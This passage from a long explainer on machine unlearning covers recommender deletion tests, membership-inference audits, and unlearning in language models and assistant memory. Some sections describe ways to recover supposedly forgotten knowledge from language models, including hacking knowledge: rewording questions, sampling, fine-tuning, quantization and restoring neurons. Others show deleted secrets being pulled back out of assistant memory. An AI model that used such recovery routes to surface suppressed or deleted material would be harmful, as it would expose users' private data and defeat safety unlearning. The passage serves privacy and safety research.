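Even the matrix factorisation model from the worked example with Nadia does not meet this condition. Flipping the sign of every number in every user and video vector leaves all the dot products unchanged, so two different sets of parameters fit the data equally well. Halfway between them, every vector is zero and the model predicts 0 for everything. This fits the data worse, so the loss has a hump between two equally low points and is not bowl-shaped.

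Deep networks, which pass data through many layers of parameters, have losses with many valleys. A network trained without Ruth's data may settle in a different valley, which one step from the old position won't reach. The curvature can also be zero in some directions, so that H has no inverse, or negative, so that the step can lead uphill. The size of H is another obstacle, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries.

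Guo and colleagues state that their method does not support non-convex losses. In the test on scene images, they applied it only to a final layer that classified the output of a deep network, which other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram images. The certificate therefore covers people whose photographs trained the final layer, but not the people in the Instagram images.

Prakash and colleagues apply a Newton-style step to recommenders anyway, assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped close to the trained model. They replace H with a rough estimate of curvature that the training software already keeps for each parameter. They freeze the original parameters and store the correction in a small add-on, which they train to rank the deleted items below others while keeping the remaining predictions close to the old ones. They tested the method with up to 20 per cent of the data deleted,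 and report that it runs up to three times as fast as strong retraining-based alternatives.

This falls short of certified removal. A model never trained on the deleted items might still rank some of them highly, so pushing them down resembles suppression. The researchers also describe the correction as reversible, so a company that removed the add-on would have its old model back, with Ruth's influence intact.

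### Unlearning in recommenders

Where no proof applies, researchers have to test. Lubitzsch and colleagues published ERASE in March 2026 partly because earlier tests deleted implausibly large amounts of data at once, up to 5 per cent. For Bol, a European online shop with more than 13 million users, that would mean 650,000 people requesting deletion on the same day. ERASE instead uses a long series of small deletion requests.

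The study covers nine public datasets and three tasks: predicting a customer's next shopping basket, the next click or song in a session, and a person's taste in films or food from ratings. The researchers tested seven approximate unlearning methods, four of which use influence functions. The other three, which did well in a 2023 competition, are cruder. For example, they add noise to the parameters or reset some of them, then train the model briefly on the retained data.

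One kind of request concerns sensitive items, such as alcohol or, for a new vegetarian, meat. The researchers delete the customer's records of that category and keep the rest. Because such requests are urgent, they handle one customer at a time, stopping once they have removed 0.01 per cent of all the data.

ERASE rates SCIF, which applies a Newton-like step to selected parameters, as the most consistent method. The table compares SCIF with retraining, using the recommender that performed best on each dataset. Ranking quality is a score out of 100 that is higher when a recommender places the items people choose near the top.

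| Dataset | Customers with sensitive items still in their top 20: retrained → SCIF | Ranking quality: retrained → SCIF |
|---|---|---|
| Dunnhumby (retail) | 0% → 0% | 9.7 → 4.4 |
| Instacart (groceries) | 37% → 82% | 30.4 → 28.6 |
| 30music (songs) | 3% → 12% | 16.9 → 16.6 |
| Books (Amazon reviews) | 78% → 83% | 4.1 → 0.2 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.1% → 1.0% | 9.5 → 8.7 |
| Food (Amazon reviews) | 50% → 46% | 1.1 → 1.8 |

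On Instacart, SCIF took about a second per request, while retraining took a day, but more than twice as many customers still saw items they had asked to be rid of as after retraining. On Books, SCIF ruined the recommendations. A broken recommender can appear to forget well, so forgetting scores need to be read together with ranking quality. The method that beat retraining at forgetting by 18 points on the food reviews also saw its ranking quality fall from 1.1 to 0.1.

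Retraining is an imperfect benchmark here too. On the food data, SCIF produced better recommendations than retraining did, and the researchers suspect that the retrained models ran out of training time. That fits some of their results, but retraining on this dataset took only about four of the 24 hours available. SCIF starts from a finished model and also uses retained data, so some of its advantage may come from extra training.

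The other kind of request removes spam. The researchers added fake sessions that promoted certain items, equal to 1 per cent of the training data, and then unlearned them in batches of 256 fake accounts. On a dataset of shopping clicks, SCIF restored ranking quality to the level of a retrained model. On NowP, a dataset of songs that people mentioned on social media, ranking quality was 5.4 per cent below that level before unlearning and 4.6 per cent below it afterwards, so SCIF repaired about a seventh of the damage.

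Many methods get worse as requests accumulate. Noise that does little harm when added once can do a lot after hundreds of repetitions, and resetting parameters linked to spam can damage recommendations of popular items that appeared in the same sessions. Processing requests in batches helps. In a trial on part of the shopping-click data, SCIF's ranking quality was 33.6 when it removed 256 accounts at a time and 1.6 when it removed them one by one. But batches of that size could make someone with an addiction wait for 255 other requests, when theirs should be handled without that delay.

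The researchers concluded from interviews with practitioners that a usable unlearning method should run about 1,000 times as fast as retraining and come within about 1 per cent of its effectiveness. Most of the methods they tested fell short on speed or effectiveness.

### Keeping data in order to remove it

The Newton update uses Δ, the gradient of Ruth's record, which can't be computed without the record. The method by Prakash and colleagues also trains on the items it is supposed to remove. A company that uses such methods must keep Ruth's data after she has asked for its deletion, and if it processes requests in batches, it may keep the data for months. During that time a hacker could steal the data or an employee could read it. Retraining and sharding avoid this problem because they need only the remaining data.

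*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate the gradient of deleted data without keeping that data. At the end of training, the company stores the total gradient of all the data. When Ruth asks for deletion, the company erases her rows immediately. Later it computes the gradient of the remaining data and subtracts this from the stored total, which leaves the gradient of what she deleted. In the example with three viewers, the stored total is 0 and the remaining two records give 4, so Ruth's gradient is −4.

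The RELOAD method first takes one step that increases the model's error on the deleted data. It then resets the parameters that seem most closely tied to that data and trains the model again on the remaining data. In a test with photographs of house numbers, the researchers tried to make a network forget the digit 8. The network still recognised an 8 after the first step, but read it as a 2 after the reset. The researchers also removed information about chosen individuals from a language model with 7 billion parameters in under eight minutes, using less than 0.025 per cent of the retained data.

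The stored gradient is itself computed from Ruth's data. Newatia and colleagues argue that reconstructing records from such a sum is hard in practice, and they cite attempts to reconstruct images that gave mostly unrecognisable results. A recommender could be more exposed, for the same reason that a phone's update can reveal what its owner watched. If Ruth were the only person to leave, subtracting the gradients would give non-zero values for the videos she interacted with and zero for the rest, once regularisation is accounted for. The company could then recover most of her watch list from a file it had kept so that it could remove her data from the model.

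### Comparing the model before and after

Deletion can also reveal what someone deleted. Suppose an outsider knows that three people watched the clip and sees the app's prediction fall from 5 minutes to 3 when Ruth leaves. The total was 15 minutes and is now 6, so Ruth watched for 9. The outsider could not have worked this out from either prediction alone.

Exact retraining doesn't protect deleted data from an attacker who can compare the model before and after the deletion. Neel and colleagues describe an attack in which Chen and colleagues compared SISA models in this way to infer whose data had been in the training set. The random term that Guo and colleagues add to the training loss doesn't solve the problem either, because they draw it once, during training, and it is the same in both versions of the model.

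After each deletion, Neel and colleagues' method starts from the old model, takes a few ordinary training steps on the remaining data, and adds fresh noise to the parameters before publication. If one published model satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the pair from before and after a deletion satisfies it with 2ε and 2δ. As with repeated updates, the protection weakens with each version an observer sees. The proof also assumes a convex loss, so it does not extend to most deep networks.

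A company could instead wait to publish a new model until many people have left and new data has arrived. An observer would then find it harder to attribute a change to Ruth, but her influence would remain in the published model during the wait. An observer also needs to have seen both the old and new versions, which is easier for a business partner with a copy of the model than for someone scrolling through a feed.

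### Exposing people who stayed

*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that Ruth's deletion can also expose people who did not ask for deletion. One could argue that Ruth accepts the risk to herself when she makes her request, but that argument does not cover the others.

The paper's simplest example uses a median. Suppose five people watch betting videos for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 minutes a week, and the app publishes the median, 30. Ruth, whose figure is 90, deletes her data. If the app takes the lower of the two middle numbers that remain, it now publishes 20. Ruth has learned that someone else's figure is exactly 20, which she could not have learned by staying.

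An exact median always reveals somebody's number, so the leak might be due to the median itself. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that a company can carry out once with differential privacy, but that leaks nearly everything if the company repeats it after each deletion. An early version of the attack, adapted from other researchers' work, shows how the leak happens.

A hypothetical company keeps a secret list of people who have sought help for gambling. For every person who might be on it, an attacker has added a large number of fake entries, always a multiple of three. The company divides each person's number of entries by 3 and publishes how many people have a remainder of 2. At first the published count is 0, because people who are really on the list have one extra entry and so a remainder of 1, while everyone else has a remainder of 0. The attacker then deletes two of Nadia's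 fake entries. If she is on the list, her remainder becomes 2 and the published count rises to 1. If she isn't, her remainder becomes 1 and the count stays at 0. He deletes a third fake entry to restore her original remainder, then moves on to the next person.

If the company adds a little noise to each answer, the attacker can ask about overlapping groups of people and combine the results to reconstruct the list. This version of the attack needs a huge number of fake entries, but the paper's main theorem reduces that to a number that need only grow very slowly with the size of the dataset. The theorem shows that matching retraining perfectly does not guarantee privacy for the people who remain. However, the task is artificial, and the theorem does not show that anyone could carry out the attack on a working video recommender.

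Cohen and colleagues propose an additional standard, under which someone who sees the original model and then requests deletions should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original model and the deleted values already reveal. A published sum meets this standard because anyone who knows the old total and the deleted value can calculate the new total. But a company that ignored every deletion request would apparently meet it too, since its model would never change. The standard can therefore only supplement a requirement to remove the data.

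Unlearning can also make a model less accurate for the people whose data remains. Shrishak notes that some groups are more likely than others to ask for deletion, and that groups with little data to begin with suffer most when records are deleted. He recommends checking a model's accuracy for each group after unlearning. For example, if many people who have stopped gambling delete their histories, the recommender will have fewer examples of such people and may become worse at recognising them.

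## Testing whether a model has forgotten

Suppose the app used Ruth's profile photo, among many others, to train a model that estimates people's ages. She deletes the photo, and the app runs an unlearning method. The probability the model assigns to her correct age group falls from 95 to 60 per cent. That drop alone doesn't show whether the method worked. A model that had never used her photo might also assign 60 per cent, in which case the method has worked. But it might assign 80 per cent, because Ruth looks like other people of her age. The altered model would then be unusually bad at judging her face, and someone who noticed could work out that the app had once trained on her photo.

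The ideal test therefore compares many altered models with many never-exposed ones and looks for differences in either direction.

Auditors who lack a model that was never exposed to the deleted data use substitutes. Some train their own reference models on data they choose. Others compare the deleted records with similar ones that the company never used, or teach a model invented facts that it could not have learned elsewhere. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that auditors generally can't check the comparison with a retrained model, and proposes instead a test of statistical independence that they can run on the model's outputs.

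### How membership inference works

Many of these tests use membership inference, and one of the strongest versions is the likelihood ratio attack. The auditor trains a few hundred reference models. Some train on Ruth's photo and then unlearn it, while the others never use it. He runs each model on the photo and records its confidence in her correct age group, scaled so that the results for each set of models form roughly a bell curve. Then he runs the app's model on the photo and checks which curve fits its confidence better.

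Suppose the models that unlearned the photo average 2.0 on this scale, the models that never used it average 1.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. The app's model scores 2.0, which is at the peak of the first group's curve but two standard deviations from the peak of the second group's, where the height is e⁻² of the maximum. The attack's score is the ratio of the two heights, e² or about 7.4. This means the result is about 7.4 times as likely from a model that unlearned the photo as from one that never used it.

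The score is used to update the probability that the app used Ruth's photo, and is not itself that probability. If the auditor had reason to think that the app had used only one in a hundred candidate photos, a score of 7.4 would raise the probability that it used Ruth's from 1 to about 7 per cent.

A failed attack doesn't prove erasure, because the attack may be weak. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024), in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, found that most studies of unlearning use a basic attack that uses only the size of the model's error on a record. In their tests, unlearning methods that defeated this attack did not always withstand stronger ones. But strong attacks take a lot of computation. One they describe trains 256 reference models and runs the unlearning method 10,000 times on each, so testing a single method takes more than 2.5 million runs.

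Averages can also hide failures. If an attack identifies 10 people out of 1,000 with certainty and guesses at random about the other 990, it is right about 50.5 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Grimes and colleagues want researchers to report the worst cases, because people care mainly about what could happen to them. An attack tests only the outputs it examines, and Luo, Yin and colleagues could detect some deletions only in the models' internal activity.

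### The first unlearning competition

Between September and November 2023, 1,121 teams took part in the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers analysed the results in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024). The task resembled Ruth's case. A model estimated age from photos of faces, and some of the people pictured wanted their data removed. Their photos made up about 2 per cent of the training set.

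The teams submitted code without seeing the photos, the models or the attacks that the organisers would use. The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For each deleted photo, they tried many simple attacks that sorted altered models from retrained ones by their confidence. Let a be the share of altered models that an attack mistakes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it mistakes for altered ones. Each attack then gives an estimate of ε, the quantity that certified removal limits:

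ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − a) / b) and ln((1 − δ − b) / a)

An attack that guesses at random is wrong half the time in both directions, so its ε is about 0. If a is 0.2, b is 0.1 and δ is negligible, ε is ln(0.8 / 0.1), or about 2.1. The organisers kept the highest ε that any attack produced, because a poor attack's failure is little evidence that the model has forgotten the data.

The points for a photo halved with each full 0.5 of ε, so a photo with an ε of 2.1 received a sixteenth of the maximum. The organisers averaged the points over all the deleted photos. They then lowered the score if the altered models were less accurate than the retrained ones on either the retained photos or new ones.

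Most of the leading entries first damaged the model, for example by resetting some parameters or adding noise, and then repaired it with brief training on the retained photos. Several beat the best published methods. The entry with the best forgetting score discarded 99 per cent of the parameters and also lost the most points for reduced accuracy. A popular shortcut is to compare the average accuracy of the altered and retrained models on the deleted data, but the analysis discredited it, because methods that looked alike on this measure had very different forgetting scores.

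Evaluation on this scale can take far more computation than retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if a company has to run such a test each time. A company could instead test a method once and then rely on it, but only if the method works equally well on other data. When the researchers tried the leading entries on images of handwritten characters, with little or no retuning, only some still beat the older methods.

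Later work made the tests harder. Grimes and colleagues removed 1 per cent of an image collection at a time and found that one method soon reduced the model to random guessing. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes a test that avoids direct comparison with a retrained model. The researchers add a random half of a set of candidate data batches to the training set, train a model, and make it unlearn those batches. An auditor then guesses from the altered model which batches it had learned and unlearned. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be right about half the time. The researchers use the actual success rate over many runs to calculate a value that the true ε very probably exceeds.

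In tests, two recent methods whose guarantees do not require a bowl-shaped loss had ε values small enough to be consistent with those guarantees. For common methods without a guarantee, such as further training on the retained data, ε often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, an ε of that size sets no meaningful limit. The test can refute a claim of erasure but can't confirm one, because a better auditor might have guessed more accurately.

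### Questioning a language model

A language model may refuse to answer a question but answer the same question when it is worded differently. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, measured how much this matters in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. Microsoft Research announced the study on 30 November in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

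Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They then used six methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. Four of the methods train the model's parameters further (fine-tuning). The other two leave the parameters unchanged and add material to each question to steer the answer.

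The standard test uses plain questions. Its main score, Forget Quality, is close to 1 if the model behaves very similarly, on questions about the forgotten authors, to a model that never learned about them. For the harder test, a second language model reworded and reframed 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight broad styles, retrying when an attempt failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply revealed.

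| Method | How it works | Forget Quality for 2, 10 and 20 authors | Replies that leaked under varied questioning (2 authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Penalises the original answers | 0.919, 0.965, 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Simplified form of NPO | 0.999, 0.924, 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | Also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919, 0.988, 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Redirects the model's internal activity | 0.765, 0.466, 0.581 | 84.3% |
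| SPUL | Adds learned numbers to the question | 0.266, 0.006, 0.001 | Not tested |
| ICUL | Adds examples, including a wrong answer | 0.405, 0.088, 0.006 | Not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO made the model forget almost perfectly according to the standard test, but when questioned in varied ways, the model still leaked what it was supposed to forget nearly as often as if it had unlearned nothing. The standard measures also gave conflicting results. NPO scored 29.4 for the two authors on a membership inference measure where 0 is ideal, despite its Forget Quality of 0.919.

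SPUL and ICUL failed the standard test as the number of authors grew, so the researchers did not test them further. SPUL's failure was hard to see in its developers' measure, accuracy on the forgotten questions, which fell only from 64.1 to 59.5 per cent.

When the researchers translated the plain questions into seven other languages, only 2.95 per cent of replies contained leaks. They counted leaks by word overlap, which can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

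The leak rates are uncertain. A person checked ten of the replies and agreed with the automated judge on seven. In one of the other three, the judge counted a leak when the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, although the correct answer was a florist and a game developer.

Some correct answers may also be guesses. In the paper's main example, the model gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model never trained on data about him might infer from his name. The study compares leak rates with those of the model before unlearning, not with those of a model never trained on the data, so it doesn't separate guessing from remembering. But guessing can't explain one reply that reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his style.

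The study shows that a high score on plain questions is poor evidence of erasure, but it can't show how often a deployed product would leak. Its model is much smaller than those behind the main AI assistants, and it learned about each author from 20 tidy questions and answers. Facts about a real person may appear in many documents and in many forms, which could make them harder to remove. A product may also have filters that this model lacked, or stop a user who keeps trying.

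Forgotten material can also reappear without specially worded prompts. Many tests record only the answer that the model rates most probable, but assistants usually choose their words partly at random. *Leak@k* found that with almost all existing unlearning methods, sensitive information reliably reappears when researchers sample answers this way. If a forgotten fact has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in each answer, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent.

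### Suppression and relearning

A model can leak in this way if unlearning has only suppressed the facts and left them in the parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*) examined this by looking inside models that had unlearned knowledge about hacking. That isn't personal data, but the unlearning methods included NPO and SimNPO.

Some of these models scored about 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options, no better than chance. The researchers then ignored the letters the models chose and compared the probabilities they gave to the full text of each answer. According to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026), 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model of this kind has about 460,000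 neurons, the small units that carry out its calculations. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers the most probable again.

If such a small change can bring back an answer, later training may do so by accident. Suppose the app suppresses betting videos by subtracting 0.5 from all their scores without changing the embeddings. Other users then watch a few new betting videos to the end, and training shrinks the 0.5 to reduce the model's errors. The scores of all betting videos rise, including that of the tipster's clip, which nobody has watched since Ruth left. A language model may start giving suppressed answers again in a similar way if unlearning has taught it to avoid a whole subject.

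In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they should have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

Choosing unrelated facts matters because fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests re-teach the model what it had forgotten by giving it too much new information. They also found that results vary a lot from task to task, so a recovery rate from one experiment may not apply to other tasks.

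An adaptive model never stops training, so suppressed material could return without anyone trying to recover it. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can have the same effect. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, an online essay, describes a 2024 experiment in which storing each parameter in only 4 bits restored a substantial share of the forgotten knowledge. Unlearning often changes parameters only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. For example, if unlearning moves a parameter from 0.26 to 0.21, rounding to the nearest quarter turns both values into 0.25. A company that tests a model only on the day of unlearning would miss both effects.

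### What an outsider can verify

Ruth could look for traces of her data by watching her feed or asking an assistant about herself. She would find a failure if the assistant repeated something that only her deleted messages contained, but she would learn little if it didn't. An expert with a copy of all the parameters could do more, but Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that even the parameters can't prove erasure.

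Their reason is that different data can produce the same model. In the earlier example, watch times of 9, 2 and 4 minutes gave a model with the value 5. Watch times of 4 and 6 minutes would also have given 5, so no one can tell from the number alone whether Ruth's 9 minutes contributed to it.

Deep networks have a similar weakness. They usually learn in small steps, each based on the average gradient of a small batch of records. A dishonest company could replace every batch in its training log that includes Ruth's data with a batch of other people's records that has almost the same average gradient. The log would then indicate that the model was trained without her data, even though the company had not changed the model. Thudi and colleagues showed that such forgery is possible with standard models and datasets.

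They conclude that a company can support a claim of unlearning only by using a procedure that removes the data's influence and giving auditors evidence that it carried out the procedure correctly. They suggest that verifiable computation, a family of techniques for proving that a computer ran the stated program, is a promising way to provide this evidence.

Certified removal is defined by the probability of each result from retraining, not by what other data could have produced, so the forgery argument doesn't defeat it. In the example, the remaining viewers watched for 2 and 4 minutes, and retraining on their data gives 3, not 5. But an outsider with a single finished model can't observe the probabilities that the definition uses. Sarmasarkar and colleagues estimate ε by running the training and unlearning procedures many times, and their auditor also knows the starting parameters and the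 order of the data. An auditor would need the company's cooperation to do this.

The independence test covers only what the model's outputs reveal now, regardless of the model's history. It would be more suitable for someone who fears exposure than for someone who objects to the company still using what it learned from her.

Users can also add a distinctive pattern to their data before training and check after deletion whether the model still reacts to it. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a company can cheat on such checks.

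Auditing the process can also miss retained data, because proof that the company ran the right program on a list of remaining records doesn't show that the list excludes all the deleted data. If the company had kept a copy of Ruth's rows under another account number, it could retrain on them and still pass the audit.

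## Summaries and memories that AI assistants write about users

Unlearning methods and audits deal with what a model's parameters retain, but an AI assistant can also keep what Ruth told it as ordinary text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write and store notes about their users, then give those notes to the model in later conversations. If Ruth deletes a message, the notes based on it often remain.

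### How an assistant builds its memory

Chatting with an assistant almost never changes the model's parameters. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, distinguishes what a model learned in training from its context, the text it receives each time it writes a reply. Assistant memory is text that the application saves and later copies into the context.

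*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how memory software typically works. When a message comes in, the software compares embeddings to find related stored memories. It gives the language model these memories, the new message and the last few messages. The model then writes new memories, such as a short fact, an update to an older fact or a summary of the session. The software stores each one with its own embedding so that later searches can find it. A new summary can therefore draw on an older summary, which may itself draw on an even older one.

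Suppose Ruth tells an assistant in April that she has lost £600 betting since March. The assistant saves the fact "Ruth has lost £600 on betting" and writes a summary of the session. A week later she asks for help with a budget. The software retrieves the summary, and the model writes the profile entry "Ruth is short of money after gambling losses." In May she deletes her original message. The fact, the summary and the profile entry remain, and the software can give them to the model the next time she asks about money.

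Some notes contain conclusions that the user never stated. In an example from Loomba and Leong, someone with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The assistant might wrongly conclude that the user no longer has the allergy and save that conclusion, which would then affect later recommendations. Deleting the question about the bakery would not necessarily correct the saved note.

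### Copies in replies, files and backups

The assistant's replies can also reveal deleted information. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a user who tells a model that he lives in Paris and later deletes the two messages that mention it. Two later replies remain, and anyone who reads them can work out where he lives.

Restricting the model to recent messages doesn't solve this. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the model sees only the last five messages. The user gives his location in the first message, and the fourth message uses it. The location then reaches the eighth message through the fourth, although the model can no longer see the first.

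She found similar problems in three commercial products. She asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it came up again in the next exchange. In Microsoft's Copilot, she removed a fact from the saved memories and told the assistant to forget it, but the assistant mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. In Google's Gemini, she deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but the remaining replies still revealed the location. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the products fail.

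Deleted text can also survive in the files where a memory program stores its data. A database may leave deleted rows on disk, a search index may only mark an embedding as deleted, and backups keep everything. Ameur and colleagues tested mem0, an open-source memory program, with six messages containing three secrets. They searched for memories about the secrets and deleted every match. None of the remaining memories contained a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files. Its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design.

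### Recovering deleted secrets with one question

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an assistant can still reveal a secret after its user has deleted the message that contained it. The study compared pairs of assistants. In each pair, one assistant received a made-up secret code, built its memory and then had the message deleted. The other went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the code. The second assistant serves as a version of the first that never saw the code, and creating it takes very little computation because neither assistant needs any training.

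The researchers stored the original messages and a summary made from them, then deleted only the message with the code. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, one direct question, "What is my ...?". It gave the exact code in 136 of 200 cases, or 68 per cent, and in 64 per cent of a second set of 200 with unfamiliar wording and types of code. Assistants that had never been exposed to the code did not produce it in either set. When the memory held the original messages but no summary, deletion reduced recovery to zero.

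The software made these summaries by joining the original messages together word for word, whereas a commercial assistant would usually shorten or rephrase them and might leave the code out. The experiment therefore shows one way deleted information can survive, but its two-thirds rate is not an estimate for commercial products. The study also did not test assistants that kept the original message, so it can't show how much the deletion reduced recovery.

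A follow-up tested whether an assistant needs a complete copy of a code to reproduce it. Each code had three parts: a region, a memorable word and a number. The researchers stored the parts in separate, labelled records and made the rule for joining them public. A search of the memory for the full code would have found nothing, but three models still reconstructed it in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. When the researchers left out the number, no model produced the full code, but the models still revealed each of the other two parts in at least 69 of every 104 cases.

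The test could also miss leaks. In one version, the instructions asked for answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Two models, Mistral and Phi-3, scored zero for recovery, although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases.

An assistant that reveals a deleted secret can also save it again. In the 76 cases where Qwen had recovered the code, it repeated the code in a new session 64 times without saving it again, and all 76 times when the researchers let it save the code again. The effect was weaker or absent in the other two models. A filter that compared each new memory with the deleted code stopped Qwen from saving it again, but did not remove the copy already in the summary.

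The remedy that worked used lineage, a record of which stored items were produced from which earlier ones. The software removed every summary made from the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages. Recovery fell to zero in every setting where the researchers tried this. However, they had a complete record of each summary's sources, which a real assistant may not have.

### Making every descendant unreadable

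It is hard to tell which messages influenced a summary. Ameur and colleagues avoid the problem by counting everything in the model's context as a source, whether or not the model seems to have used it. If Ruth's message about the £600 was in the context when the model wrote a note about her holiday, the note counts as a descendant of that message. Applying the rule doesn't require analysing the model, because the software only has to record what it put into the prompt.

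Their system, Linera, uses this lineage to encrypt the memory. It gives each message its own key, and it computes the key of a derived memory from the keys of everything the model saw:

k = H(k₁, k₂, …, kₘ, s)

Here k₁ to kₘ are the keys of the m items in the context, and s is a secret value belonging to the new memory. H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody can compute the summary's key without the key of Ruth's message, or the profile entry's key without the summary's key. The value s makes it possible to forget a mistaken note while keeping the messages behind it.

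Linera arranges message keys in a tree so that it can destroy one key and keep the rest. For eight messages, a one-way function turns one master number into two numbers, those two into four, and those four into the eight message keys. Linera stores only the master number. To destroy the key for message 3, it first stores three numbers from lower in the tree: one that generates the keys for messages 5 to 8, one that generates the keys for messages 1 and 2, and the key for message 4. It then destroys the master number. The three stored numbers can regenerate every key except the third. The working version has 32 rounds, so each deletion adds at most 32 numbers.

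Because the descendants' keys depend on the lost key, Linera doesn't have to find every copy. An old backup may still contain the encrypted summary, but nobody can decrypt it with the keys that remain.

Ameur and colleagues tested this on ten long conversations with 5,953 messages in total. They planted 71 secrets in the messages, such as a door code and the invented name of a building manager. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the memories. After deleting the messages that contained the secrets, they gave a simulated attacker every stored file and all the current keys. A secret counted as recovered if the attacker found the exact code or name, picked out its embedding from 100 candidates, or found a readable memory that mentioned its subject.

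After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. Giving each item its own unrelated key and destroying the deleted message's key still let the attacker recover 67, because the model's notes had their own keys. In 60 of those 67 cases, the exact secret was readable in a note. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

The researchers also tried a narrower lineage rule, which counted only the three most similar items in the context as a memory's sources. It erased far fewer memories, but the attacker could still find the subject of 13 secrets.

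Linera's guarantee has limits. If Ruth mentions her losses in another message, that message and its descendants survive. Linera can't retrieve copies that left the system before the deletion, or remove anything the model learned in training, which would take retraining or unlearning. A thief can still see how many memories descended from a deleted message, though not what they contained. If a tool reads the memory without Linera recording it, the lineage is incomplete.

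### How much else disappears

Counting everything in the context as a source means that deletion also erases many harmless memories. Suppose a memory descends from f messages, directly or through older summaries, and users delete a random share p of all messages. The memory survives only if all f messages do, so

P(survival) = (1 − p)^f

If deleting any source message erases the memory derived from it, and users delete 1 per cent of messages, the chance that a memory derived from 130 messages survives is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27 per cent. Deletion would therefore erase about 73 per cent of such memories, compared with about 4 per cent of memories derived from four messages.

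Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of writing memories. In the first, the model summarised whole sessions and received three related older memories. In the second, it extracted facts from four messages at a time and received no older memories. The answer score in the table, out of 100, measures how closely the assistant's answers match the correct ones word for word. It covers only questions whose supporting messages survived.

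| | Whole sessions | Four messages at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages behind a memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Memories erased after deleting 1% of messages | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Memories erased after deleting 10% of messages | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after deleting 1% and rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

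Each session memory was based on an average of 181.5 messages, but the number varied widely. Applying the formula to each memory separately gives a predicted loss of 77.2 per cent, close to the measured 73.0 per cent.

Someone like Ruth may want to delete only one message, such as a remark about betting. In a smaller run with whole-session summaries, deleting one message erased an average of 58 of the roughly 190 memories per conversation. The assistant can rewrite the lost memories from the remaining messages. After 1 per cent of messages were deleted, the larger model rewrote the memories for 169 sessions in 19 minutes, and the answer score returned to its earlier level.

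When the model writes notes from four messages at a time, deletion takes little work, and in this test the answers were also better. But the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets exactly into its notes, compared with 60 when it summarised whole sessions. An assistant that writes short, precise notes without recording which messages they came from could therefore retain more personal data after a deletion.

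mem0 shows how quickly the losses mount in existing software. It gives the model the last ten messages each time it writes a memory. When the researchers combined it with Linera and deleted the two messages with secrets, only one of 11 memories survived. In a longer run with 60 messages, three of 130 survived. A company that adopted Linera would probably have to give the model fewer messages at a time or rewrite memories after each deletion.

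### Limiting what the model sees

DeLLM, Ohrimenko's proposed system, also treats everything in the context as a source and follows the links from one message to the next. To limit how much else must be deleted along with a message, it gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen because their embeddings are close to that of the new question. Many assistants instead always include the latest exchange, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it.

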